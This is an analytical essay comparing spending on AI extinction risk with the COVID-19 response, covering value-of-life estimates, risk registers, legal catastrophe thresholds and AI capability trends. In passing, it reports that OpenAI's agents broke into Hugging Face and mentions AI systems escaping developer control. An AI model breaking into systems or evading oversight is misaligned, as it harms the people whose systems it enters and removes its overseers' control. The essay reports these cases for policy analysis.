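Jones gives a toll of 1.3 million deaths in the United States and more than 7 million worldwide, along with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. That rate is closer to the share of Americans who died, about 0.4%, than to the worldwide share of about 0.09%. All of these figures count people who died despite the response. By giving up output, the United States avoided the additional deaths it would otherwise have suffered.

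*Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) used two estimates of the death rate without any response: 0.81%, from the team at Imperial College London, and 0.44%, after an antibody survey in Indiana suggested that the virus was less deadly. At these rates, about 2.7 million or 1.45 million people would have died in a country of 330 million. In fact 1.3 million died, so the response saved either 1.4 million people or 150,000. The lost output, 4% of GDP, was then about $840 billion, so each life saved cost either $600,000 or $5.6 million. Both figures understate the lost output per life it saved, because they also count the lives that vaccines saved.

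Some of the 4% was lost without anyone choosing to give it up for safety, as when a factory closes because its foreign customers have stopped buying. Gilson describes the 4% as the cost of lockdowns and other public health measures, but Jones writes that individuals limited their own activity. One of his sources, a 2021 paper by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, found that visits to American businesses fell by 60% early in the pandemic and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. People who stay away from restaurants out of fear are still giving something up for safety, even if no law requires it.

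*Macroeconomic Outcomes and COVID-19* (Fernández-Villaverde and Jones, 2020) found that places with more deaths often lost more output too. New York City and Lombardy had many deaths and large economic losses, while South Korea, Japan, Germany and Norway had comparatively few deaths and small losses. Lost output was therefore not simply what societies gave up to save lives. A severe outbreak damages an economy whatever the government does, and early control can limit both deaths and economic losses.

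Reason's *Is Preventing COVID-19 Deaths Worth a Severe Recession?* reports that, in a model by the economist Martin Eichenbaum and two colleagues, the best containment policy more than doubles the fall in American consumption but saves about half a million lives. The additional loss caused by the policy is about $1 trillion, or $2 million per life saved.

Whether these prices were worth paying depends on the age of the people saved. The usual value of $10 million per life is for someone with about 40 years left to live, but Hall and colleagues estimate that COVID-19's victims had an average of 14.5 years left. They value a year of life at $270,000, which makes the average victim's remaining years worth $3.9 million. By that standard, $600,000 or $2 million per life was worth paying and $5.6 million was too much. Jones writes in his introduction that there is little sense that the 4% was optimal,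 although his conclusion says it "made sense". Both can be true, because spending can be worthwhile even if the money could have been better used elsewhere.

The benchmark is also too low for AI because COVID-19 mostly killed older people. An AI that killed everyone would kill people with about 40 years left to live on average, so a 0.3% risk of that means an expected loss of nearly three times as many years of life as a 0.3% risk of dying from COVID-19.

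Hall and colleagues had already calculated the most that Americans should have been willing to give up to avoid all the deaths. They multiplied the death rate by the value of a year of life (six times annual consumption) and by the years each victim lost:

0.81% × 6 × 14.5 ≈ 70% of one year's consumption

This treats every dollar given up as equally painful, but a family that has already cut its spending by half will suffer more from losing another $1,000 than it did from losing the first. Allowing for that reduces the answer to 41%, or to 28% with the lower death rate of 0.44%. Deaths under 65 account for 23 of the 41 percentage points, even though the median victim was about 75.

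Jones's 2025 paper cites the 28% as a share of GDP, but the original figure is a share of consumption, or about 19% of GDP. This is still almost five times the 4% that the country lost. But the 28% is what preventing every death would have been worth, and no available policy could have done that, so the gap doesn't prove that the country did too little.

The 41% comes to $6.1 trillion, whereas another economist, Luigi Zingales, valued the lives at stake at $65 trillion. He assumed 7.2 million deaths instead of 2.7 million and 50 lost years per victim instead of 14.5.

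### What governments pay to avoid extinction

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones's paper, Yale economist Judith Chevalier agrees that society should spend much more on AI risk but doubts that COVID-19 is the right precedent. She suggests asteroids instead, because a large one could kill everybody and governments already pay to reduce the risk.

She estimates the yearly chance of an asteroid that could end civilization at one in 700,000. Smaller asteroids that could destroy a city are more common, at one in 20,000, but only about 2% of them would hit the United States. Together these give a yearly risk to the country of about 2.4 in a million. NASA has spent up to $3 billion on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them, including a successful test in 2022, and Chevalier guesses that this has halved the risk. Over ten years, the chance of disaster falls by 12 in a million.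 In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,100 lives on average:

$3 billion ÷ 4,100 ≈ $0.75 million per life

The comparable figure in Jones's paper is $7.5 million. It is lower than $10 million because a person with 40 years left today will have only 30 left in ten years. The government therefore seems to value lives threatened by asteroids at a tenth of the standard rate.

Her estimate is rough, as she says. It treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. Also counting the other lives that NASA's work protects around the world lowers it to around $50,000. Neither change brings the value close to $7.5 million.

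Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, whereas Jones has to assume the two are equally bad. Or they may care a great deal but find tiny probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, only 9% of Americans said NASA should not work on asteroid defense, which favors the second explanation. If it is correct, the asteroid budget reflects a mistake that governments could easily repeat with AI, and is not a reason to value lives at $0.75 million.

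Her other objection is about who benefits. People who stayed home during the pandemic lowered their own risk more than anyone else's, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Spending that prevents an AI from killing everyone protects all countries equally, including those that pay nothing. If a safety programme costs $10 billion and is worth $6 billion to each of two countries, it is worth doing, but neither country will pay for it alone. Chevalier adds that some countries might respond to American restraint by taking more risks with AI themselves, which would cancel part of the benefit. In September 2025 she noted that the 2026 US budgets maintained asteroid spending but cut spending on AI risk.

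### A cheaper programme

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue for spending that doesn't require 8% or even 1% of GDP. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. Using mostly Toby Ord's estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

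They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they believe, would reduce the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. At least five in nine people would die, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points. That saves some 181,500 American lives on average. At a cautious $7 million each, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, which they discount at 7% a year:

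$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit exceeds the cost by about 60%, even without counting foreigners. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, and less cautious values for a life and for the discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 versions of the world and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This is not evidence, though many people will find it plausible. A reduction below about 0.06 points would reverse the conclusion. Shulman and Thornley are also far more optimistic than Jones about what money can do. In his baseline case, spending $400 billion lowers the risk from AI by less than 0.005 points.

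The measures have little to do with AI. Of about $320 billion in itemised costs, roughly $300 billion is for preventing pandemics, including a network that would monitor sewage and waterways for new pathogens. At most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

Shulman and Thornley can justify the pandemic measures without forecasting unprecedented disasters. They assume that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 occurs about once a century and costs the United States $16 trillion, the estimate by Cutler and Summers. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. There is no comparable record for AI, but a government can be fairly confident that pandemic prevention pays for itself even if it has no idea how dangerous AI is.

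### What the next dollar does

As with the contaminated wells in the made-up country, the next dollar may do the most good against a smaller risk. With effectiveness defined as in Jones's rule,

deaths prevented by the next dollar = expected deaths × effectiveness ÷ current spending

Current spending matters because people usually do the cheapest and most useful things first, and because measures overlap. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and sewage monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

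Good figures for current spending are scarce. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, much of it poorly suited to the worst threats. They also report that funding barely increased after COVID-19. They put worldwide spending on catastrophic risks from AI at less than $100 million a year. The next table combines these figures with the expected deaths calculated earlier and assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 for both problems.

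| Problem | Expected deaths a year | Current spending | Deaths the next $1 million prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory pandemics | 2.5 million | $3 billion | 8 |
| AI, if the risk of extinction is 1% over 20 years | 4.1 million | $100 million | 410 |
| AI, if the risk is 0.01% over 20 years | 41,000 | $100 million | 4 |

If the risk from AI is 1%, its expected death toll is less than twice that of pandemics, but an extra million dollars spent on AI risk would prevent about 50 times as many deaths as the same money spent on pandemics, because so few people are working on AI risk. If the risk is 0.01%, AI's expected death toll is one-sixtieth that of pandemics, but the extra million would still prevent half as many deaths as it would if spent on pandemics.

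These numbers are too rough to set a budget with, partly because the $3 billion is for one country while the $100 million is for the world. The AI figure is also based on Ord's estimate for 2020, and spending has grown since. In 2023 Britain alone gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. If the world now spends $3 billion a year on AI safety, the 410 in the table falls to 14. The total also depends on whether it includes companies' work to make chatbots polite and reliable, which may or may not help prevent a catastrophe.

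The assumption that money is equally effective for both problems is even more doubtful. Public health agencies know how to stockpile masks and develop vaccines, and they can test whether these work. Chevalier points out that the technology for deflecting asteroids is much better defined than anything available for AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) worries that suddenly spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, and observes that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse one another of increasing it. If the commenter is right, more spending could increase the risk, in which case a larger risk would not justify a larger budget. The commenter, who had read only a summary of Jones's paper, also asks how much it assumes each dollar reduces the risk. The model includes a figure for this,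 but Jones had to choose it without data on how well safety spending works.

### Why large programmes affect one another

Even if preventing an AI disaster and preventing a pandemic are each worth the cost, doing both may not be. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show this with two disasters that will certainly happen later unless prevented. Each would halve consumption, and preventing each costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. The welfare score in the table is −(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later), so scores closer to zero are better.

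| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People facing both disasters would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent one of them. At a price of 35% for each, their best choice is to prevent exactly one, because after paying for it they are poorer and would give up only 33% of what they have left to prevent the other.

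The two disasters also have the opposite effect on each other, because expecting one makes people willing to pay more to prevent the other. They would pay 33% to prevent a disaster if it were the only threat, but 40% if they expected the other to happen as well, since that would leave them poor and make any further loss more painful. An economist who studies one danger in isolation can therefore misjudge how much preventing it is worth. Choosing the worst danger first doesn't solve the problem. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three disasters in which the best policy is to prevent the two lesser ones and accept the worst.

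How much this matters depends on the sums involved. A government that followed Jones and spent 8% of GDP on AI safety would have noticeably less to spend on pandemics, so it would have to set the two budgets together. At $40 billion a year, the cost of Shulman and Thornley's proposed programme, the effect is negligible and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well. Martin and Pindyck also measure disasters in this model by lost consumption. Extinction is different because it leaves no one to live with lower consumption. Other deadly risks may even lower the value of preventing it, since a person who is likely to die in a pandemic anyway has fewer expected years to lose to AI.

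### AI has benefits and a virus does not

Unlike COVID-19, which nobody would want even if it were much less deadly, a slightly dangerous AI might appeal to billions of people. Jones's 2025 paper avoids weighing that appeal against the danger by assuming that companies will develop AI anyway and considering only what to spend on safety. His earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), addresses whether to develop it.

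In that paper, advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how much people value additional wealth. If each doubling of income improves their lives by the same amount, they should accept a 33% chance of extinction, according to the summary in Jones's slides. If each doubling improves their lives by less than the one before, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, because people who already live comfortably would gain little from more wealth and could lose their lives.

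If AI also cures diseases and halves death rates, even people who care little about additional wealth should accept a risk of about 25%, because it makes no difference to them whether cancer or AI kills them. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. Adult death rates double with roughly every eight years of age, so halving them would add about eight years to a life. Someone with 40 years left would then have 48, and if they cared only about living longer, they would accept up to a one in six chance of immediate death in exchange.

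The possible benefits of AI matter most when judging proposals to slow it down. About 61 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, delaying it by a year would lead to about 30 million additional deaths, more than COVID-19 caused in four years. The delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by over 0.37 percentage points. Counting years of life instead of lives would lower that threshold, since most people who die in a normal year are old. Funding safety research doesn't involve this loss of life unless it also slows development.

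No AI system has come close to halving death rates. The 25% figure describes what a self-interested person would accept, not what a company may impose on people who would refuse. It also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if the gamble failed. Jones himself cautions that none of these results are predictions or recommendations (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2024).

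## How governments and companies rank the two risks

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, ranks the dangers facing the country. A pandemic and the loss of drinking water share first place. The register does not rank AI, although officials write about it elsewhere.

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says the register covers 87 risks, from heatwaves to terrorist attacks. For each, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event they consider plausible. They then score how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

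### The pandemic scenario

In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the worst case is a new respiratory disease that makes half the population ill. Of those who fall ill, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. For a population of about 67 million, that gives

67 million × 50% × 2.5% ≈ 840,000 deaths

along with 1.34 million people in hospital. The 2026 edition keeps the assumption that up to half the population falls ill. COVID-19 killed over 200,000 people in the UK, according to the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), part of its new pandemic strategy. The worst case is therefore about four times as deadly, but officials do not present it as a prediction. It describes a pandemic that neither the government nor the public manages to slow, whereas the 200,000 died despite lockdowns and vaccines.

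The percentages seem to be much older than COVID-19. An earlier government assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), put the worst case for pandemic influenza at 750,000 deaths. The same two percentages give exactly that number for a population of 60 million, about Britain's size in the mid-2000s. If officials did use them, the worst case has risen by 90,000 deaths only because the population has grown. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, complained that the 2023 edition's figures still seemed to be based on influenza and appeared too low. The complaint is reasonable, since SARS killed about a tenth of the people known to have caught it, though it also spread much less easily. The government used the same hospital and death rates again in 2025.

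### What officials expected before 2020

Since a pandemic did arrive, we can use the older assessment to test the method. Officials had put a pandemic in the highest class for impact, and their estimate of 750,000 deaths was reasonable. In March 2020, Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, about two-thirds of the government's figure.

But the officials had planned for influenza. The 2017 register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, which would have included a new coronavirus, with a worst case of several thousand people ill and up to 100 dead. COVID-19 killed about 2,000 times as many.

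The government had assumed that a plan for influenza would also work for other diseases that spread through the air. Some of it did, but the influenza plans were mostly about coping with large numbers of sick and dead people, and the country had no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that planning now covers all five ways a disease can spread, including through food and insect bites.

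The old scenario also left out most of the harm the response would cause. Officials expected up to 20% of workers to be absent for two or three weeks at the peak, because they were ill or caring for someone who was. In May 2020 the government was paying most of the wages for almost 9 million jobs, because it had told the workers to stay at home or their employers had no work for them.

Anyone who writes a worst-case scenario for AI could make the same mistake, and would have no earlier AI disasters to learn from. A country that prepared for AI-run cyberattacks on its power grid would not be much better prepared for a virus designed with AI's help.

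### Likelihood and impact

Officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. These are the scales from the 2025 edition:

| Score | Chance that the scenario happens | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
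| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials combine deaths and costs with effects on essential services, public behaviour, the environment, security and international relations to produce a single impact score. They then plot the impact and likelihood scores on a grid known as a risk matrix.

A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. If the worst case is still 840,000 deaths, a 5–25% chance means 42,000 to 210,000 expected deaths over five years. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) notes that the only other risk with both a catastrophic impact and a high likelihood is the failure of the water supply. In a separate assessment in June 2026, UKHSA, the government's health security agency, also ranked respiratory infections that could cause a pandemic as the top health threat.

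Officials score the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but that of attacks over two, because the threat from attackers can change quickly. A 5% chance over two years is about 12% over five if the risk stays constant, so an attack can have the same score as a natural hazard but be more than twice as likely over the same period. Comparisons between natural and deliberate pandemics need to correct for this difference.

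### AI as a chronic risk

The British government classes AI, like climate change, as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. The matrix contains only "acute" risks, which happen at a particular time and need an emergency response. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks without scoring any, on the grounds that estimates of probability and impact are less useful for problems that last for decades and affect many parts of society.

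The analysis of AI mostly covers biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. A diagram of AI's links to other risks includes the possibility that advanced AI will help people design biological weapons. The analysis doesn't estimate deaths or discuss AI systems that escape human control, the danger that worries Paul Christiano most.

AI does affect the matrix indirectly, because officials who assess an acute risk must consider how AI and other chronic risks could make it worse. For example, AI can automate cyberattacks and let less skilled people carry them out. Any deaths from an AI-designed virus would count towards the risk of biological attack or of a pandemic. This avoids counting the deaths twice, but it also means that nobody adds up the total risk from AI.

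The Centre for Long-Term Resilience objected in 2023 that AI should be among the acute risks because it could also cause acute harm, including accidents and cyberattacks. The case for this is stronger now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. The break-in fits the government's definition of an acute risk, which is a single event that requires an urgent response.

Civil servants use scenarios for longer-term planning. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that government scientists first developed in 2023. Its five scenarios range from slow progress to a take-off that brings rapid growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Ministers can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in very different futures. The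 scenarios don't show whether AI should rank above or below a pandemic, and AI's absence from the matrix doesn't mean officials think the risk is low.

### The American assessment

The United States has assessed the risks of AI and pandemics together. A 2022 law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, ordered the government to assess dangers that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The research institute RAND published the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, for the Department of Homeland Security in October 2024. It covers six hazards: severe pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, AI, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets.

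RAND concluded that the overall danger had grown in recent years and would probably grow further over the next decade. It thought AI might add to the danger by destabilising governments, economies and infrastructure, or even by leaving humanity without control over its future. AI might also worsen other hazards on the list, including pandemics and nuclear war.

RAND did not rank the six hazards by expected deaths. A ranking would have made the estimate for AI look as reliable as the one for asteroids, even though scientists can base the asteroid estimate on craters and counts of objects in space. Without a ranking, Congress learned which dangers to worry about, but not how to divide a budget among them.

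Other American agencies had the same difficulty on a smaller scale in 2024, when those that protect infrastructure such as water and energy had to assess the risks AI posed to it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, found that Homeland Security's guidance did not direct them to fully measure how much harm an attack could do or how probable it was. Without those measurements, an agency can list its AI risks but has no sound basis for ranking them.

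### How a matrix can reverse the order

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the problem in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. An example on the British scales, with invented figures, shows how:

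| Risk | Chance in five years | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical accident | 6% | 1,100 | 4 | 5 | 66 |
| Engineered virus | 4% | 1 million | 3 | 5 | 40,000 |

If the impact scores depend on deaths alone, the chemical accident ranks higher because it is slightly more likely. The virus would kill 900 times as many people, but both score 5 for impact because the matrix gives that score to any event with more than 1,000 deaths.

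On the British scale, the upper limit of each class of deaths is five times that of the class below. If the scale continued this way past 5, its top score, COVID-19's toll in Britain would score 8, the worst-case pandemic 9, and the death of everyone in the country 11. On the actual scale all three score 5, which hides the differences that the comparison between AI and COVID-19 is largely about.

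Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random if the common risks are mild and the severe ones are rare, as is often true of disasters. Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, that they always add up to 0.75, and that anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has one high score, so it ranks as medium. A risk with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has no high scores, so it ranks as low. But the expected harm, which is frequency times severity, is 0.065 for the first and 0.14 for the second. Under these assumptions, every medium risk has a lower expected harm than every low one.

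In the British matrix, loss of drinking water has the same two scores as a pandemic that could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The 2025 edition put loss of drinking water in the lowest of the five impact classes. The government raised its impact score to 5, the highest, in 2026, after further analysis found much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected. The new score may well be right, but such a large change in one year suggests that the risk was hard to score.

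Defenders of matrices say they are for discussion and were never meant to replace calculation. Officials who disagree about whether a risk is a 3 or a 4 have to explain their reasons, and may discover they had different events in mind. The register also shows how uncertain each score is, and outside experts review the scores. The exact order hardly matters for much emergency planning, because Britain prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as large numbers of casualties or the loss of electricity. A hospital with a backup generator, for example, is better prepared for both a storm and a cyberattack.

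This is a good defence of the matrix as a planning tool, but a less convincing one when people use it to set priorities. Yet the UK government says consistent scales let readers "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". Printing the estimated deaths beside each score would be a simple improvement. An exceedance curve would be better, where the data allow one.

### What counts as a catastrophe

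Laws and company policies on AI also use the word "catastrophic", but for much smaller events than COVID-19. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

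New York's legislature originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries in its RAISE Act. The amended version follows California's definition.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets no minimum death toll for what it calls "systemic risk". Companies that sign it agree to assess four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also report serious incidents, including any death their model led to.

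Developers' policies tend to have higher thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, but it has since rewritten the policy. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 bases its limits on what a model can do, such as how much it would help an attacker, and gives no number of deaths.

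The last column of the table shows the pandemic's 22.1 million excess deaths divided by each threshold. In that column, "thousands" means anything from 2,000 to 10,000.

| Source | What reaches the threshold | COVID-19's toll as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, incident reports | 1 death | 22.1 million |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | 442,000 |
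| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same | 442,000 |
| UK register, top score for deaths | More than 1,000 deaths in the UK | 22,100 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | 2,210–11,050 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars | 2,210–11,050 |
| EU code, systemic risk | No number | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No number | None |

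Using the 7.0 million reported deaths would make the multiples about a third as large. British deaths are a fairer comparison for the British threshold, and COVID-19 killed about 200 times that number in Britain. The Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths is high compared with all the other thresholds.

An AI accident that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California's law but would fall short of OpenAI's "severe harm" unless it also did enormous economic damage or gravely injured many more people. California's threshold applies to each incident separately, so the roughly 40 deaths that lawsuits and news reports link to chatbots would not reach it even if there were 400.

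### Why a legal threshold can be low

A law such as California's serves a different purpose from a list of national priorities. It determines when one company has to take precautions, which is why it can reasonably call 51 serious injuries catastrophic, even if it may seem absurd to use the same word for 22 million deaths. The law mainly requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. These duties cost far less than a national programme against pandemics, so it makes sense to require them for much smaller dangers.

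A threshold also sets the smallest harm that counts, not the harm that lawmakers expect. If California had set it at 22 million deaths, a developer who foresaw a one in ten chance of killing a million people would not have had to plan for it. No industrial accident has come close to COVID-19's toll. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, probably the worst, killed several thousand people by most counts. The Chernobyl nuclear accident killed about 30 within a few months, and would have passed California's threshold for harm to people only because more than 100 others suffered acute radiation sickness. A law that excluded accidents of this size would leave out nearly everything that regulators of dangerous industries try to prevent.

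Small accidents can also reveal faults that might later cause large ones. American investigators look into some aircraft incidents in which nobody was hurt, because the same fault could bring down a full plane. The EU's requirement to report even a single death serves a similar purpose, since a regulator who waited for thousands of deaths might lose years in which the company could have fixed the fault.

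A government that divides its budget among national risks needs a threshold for catastrophe much higher than 50 deaths. More than 1,500 people die on Britain's roads every year, so by that standard traffic would cause a catastrophe every two weeks. Ministers could not use it to choose between road safety, pandemic vaccines and research on AI.

A low legal threshold for "catastrophe" does harm when someone gives the probability of a catastrophe and readers imagine something far larger. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's 62% forecast for 2050 requires only 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Since that death threshold is almost the same as California's, a headline writer could call the forecast a 62% chance of an AI catastrophe, and many readers would picture another COVID-19.

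## The February 2020 analogy and the memory of the pandemic

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer (2026), who runs a company that makes an AI writing tool, compared February 2026 to the last weeks before COVID-19 changed daily life. He thinks AI is at the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid". People viewed his post on X more than 80 million times within about ten days, according to *The AI panic ignores something important* (Olson, 2026).

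Shumer writes almost entirely about jobs. He says he can describe an app to an AI, leave for four hours and come back to finished work, and he expects lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years. He advises readers to practise with AI for an hour a day and build up savings. The longer version on his website briefly discusses biological weapons and AI that escapes control, but the version in *Fortune* doesn't mention anyone dying. His "bigger than Covid" is therefore not a claim about whether AI will kill more than 22.1 million people.

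Shumer does not set out formal premises, but his argument seems to need three:

1. AI's abilities are growing exponentially, as infections did in early 2020.
2. People underestimate exponential growth, so they dismiss warnings that are correct.
3. The effects will come suddenly and reach nearly everyone.

### Days and months

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. In the worst-hit European countries, COVID-19 cases at first doubled every 2 to 3.5 days, according to *Challenges in control of COVID-19*. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review of 11 other estimates, gives doubling times of 2.3 to 7.4 days.

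The usual measure for AI comes from METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. Newer estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 89 days for the period since 2024, and in May the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months, using an 80% success rate.

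| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in three weeks | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in Europe, early 2020 | 3 days | 128-fold | 1 month |
| AI task length since 2024 (METR) | 89 days | 18% | 2.4 years |
| AI task length at 80% success (AI Security Institute) | 4.2 months | 12% | 3.5 years |
| AI task length, earlier estimate (METR) | 7 months | 7% | 5.8 years |

Someone who ignored the virus for three weeks in early 2020 missed a more than hundredfold rise in cases, whereas someone who ignores AI for three weeks misses a rise of less than a fifth. A thousandfold increase in a few years would still be extraordinary, but it would leave people time to notice and respond.

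Exponential growth also ends. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, dislikes Shumer's analogy because infections followed a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* gives the equation:

new cases per day = *r* × *C* × (1 − *C* ÷ *K*)

Here *C* is the number of cases so far, *K* the final number, and *r* the initial growth rate. When an epidemic has reached 1% of its final size, it grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential would, so nobody can tell from the early data when growth will end. Coogan, who co-hosts a technology show, is right about the general shape but wrong about why the first wave slowed. It slowed because people kept apart in the spring of 2020, long before the virus ran out of hosts. He thinks AI itself has plenty of room to grow, but that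 people will experience its growth as a series of S-shaped curves with bottlenecks between them.

A slight slowdown in growth can make a long extrapolation far too high. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* simulates epidemics in which new cases are proportional to *C*^0.96 instead of *C*. With one initial case and a growth rate of 0.4 a day, the exponential curve reaches about 22,000 cases after 25 days, while the slower one reaches about 4,500. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the seven-month trend to 2030 and projects AI about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, but cautions that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. The figure also equates task length with capability, although a worker who can handle a month-long project is not 160 times as capable as one who can handle an hour's work.

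The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's tasks are limited to programming and AI research. METR's chart doesn't measure lost jobs or the chance of an AI takeover. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark's design isn't good enough to justify how much people rely on it. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best systems reached that length in the spring of 2026. So there is good evidence that AI's ability to write software grew exponentially until then, but much less evidence for anything else.

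### From capability to harm

In an epidemic, deaths follow infections at a fairly steady ratio and after a fairly steady delay:

deaths today ≈ share of infected people who die × infections about three weeks ago

Suppose 1% of infected people die, about three weeks after catching the virus, and ten people die today. Then about 1,000 people caught it on one day three weeks ago. If daily infections have doubled every three days since, 128,000 people are catching it today, and about 1,280 of them will die even if all transmission stops tonight. This combination of delayed deaths and fast-growing infections is why February 2020 seemed so normal, and why the people who were worried turned out to be right so quickly.

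AI has no such ratio, so a steady rise in its abilities is compatible with almost any pattern of harm. If the tasks that AI can complete become twice as long, deaths will not necessarily double, and there may be none. Harm could also jump suddenly. Suppose that making a biological weapon takes ten difficult steps and that AI can guide an amateur through only nine of them, so the amateur fails. A small improvement that adds the tenth step could then increase the danger enormously, although the chart of AI's abilities would show nothing unusual that month. Better AI may also help the people who detect and treat the resulting disease.

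### Sudden and general?

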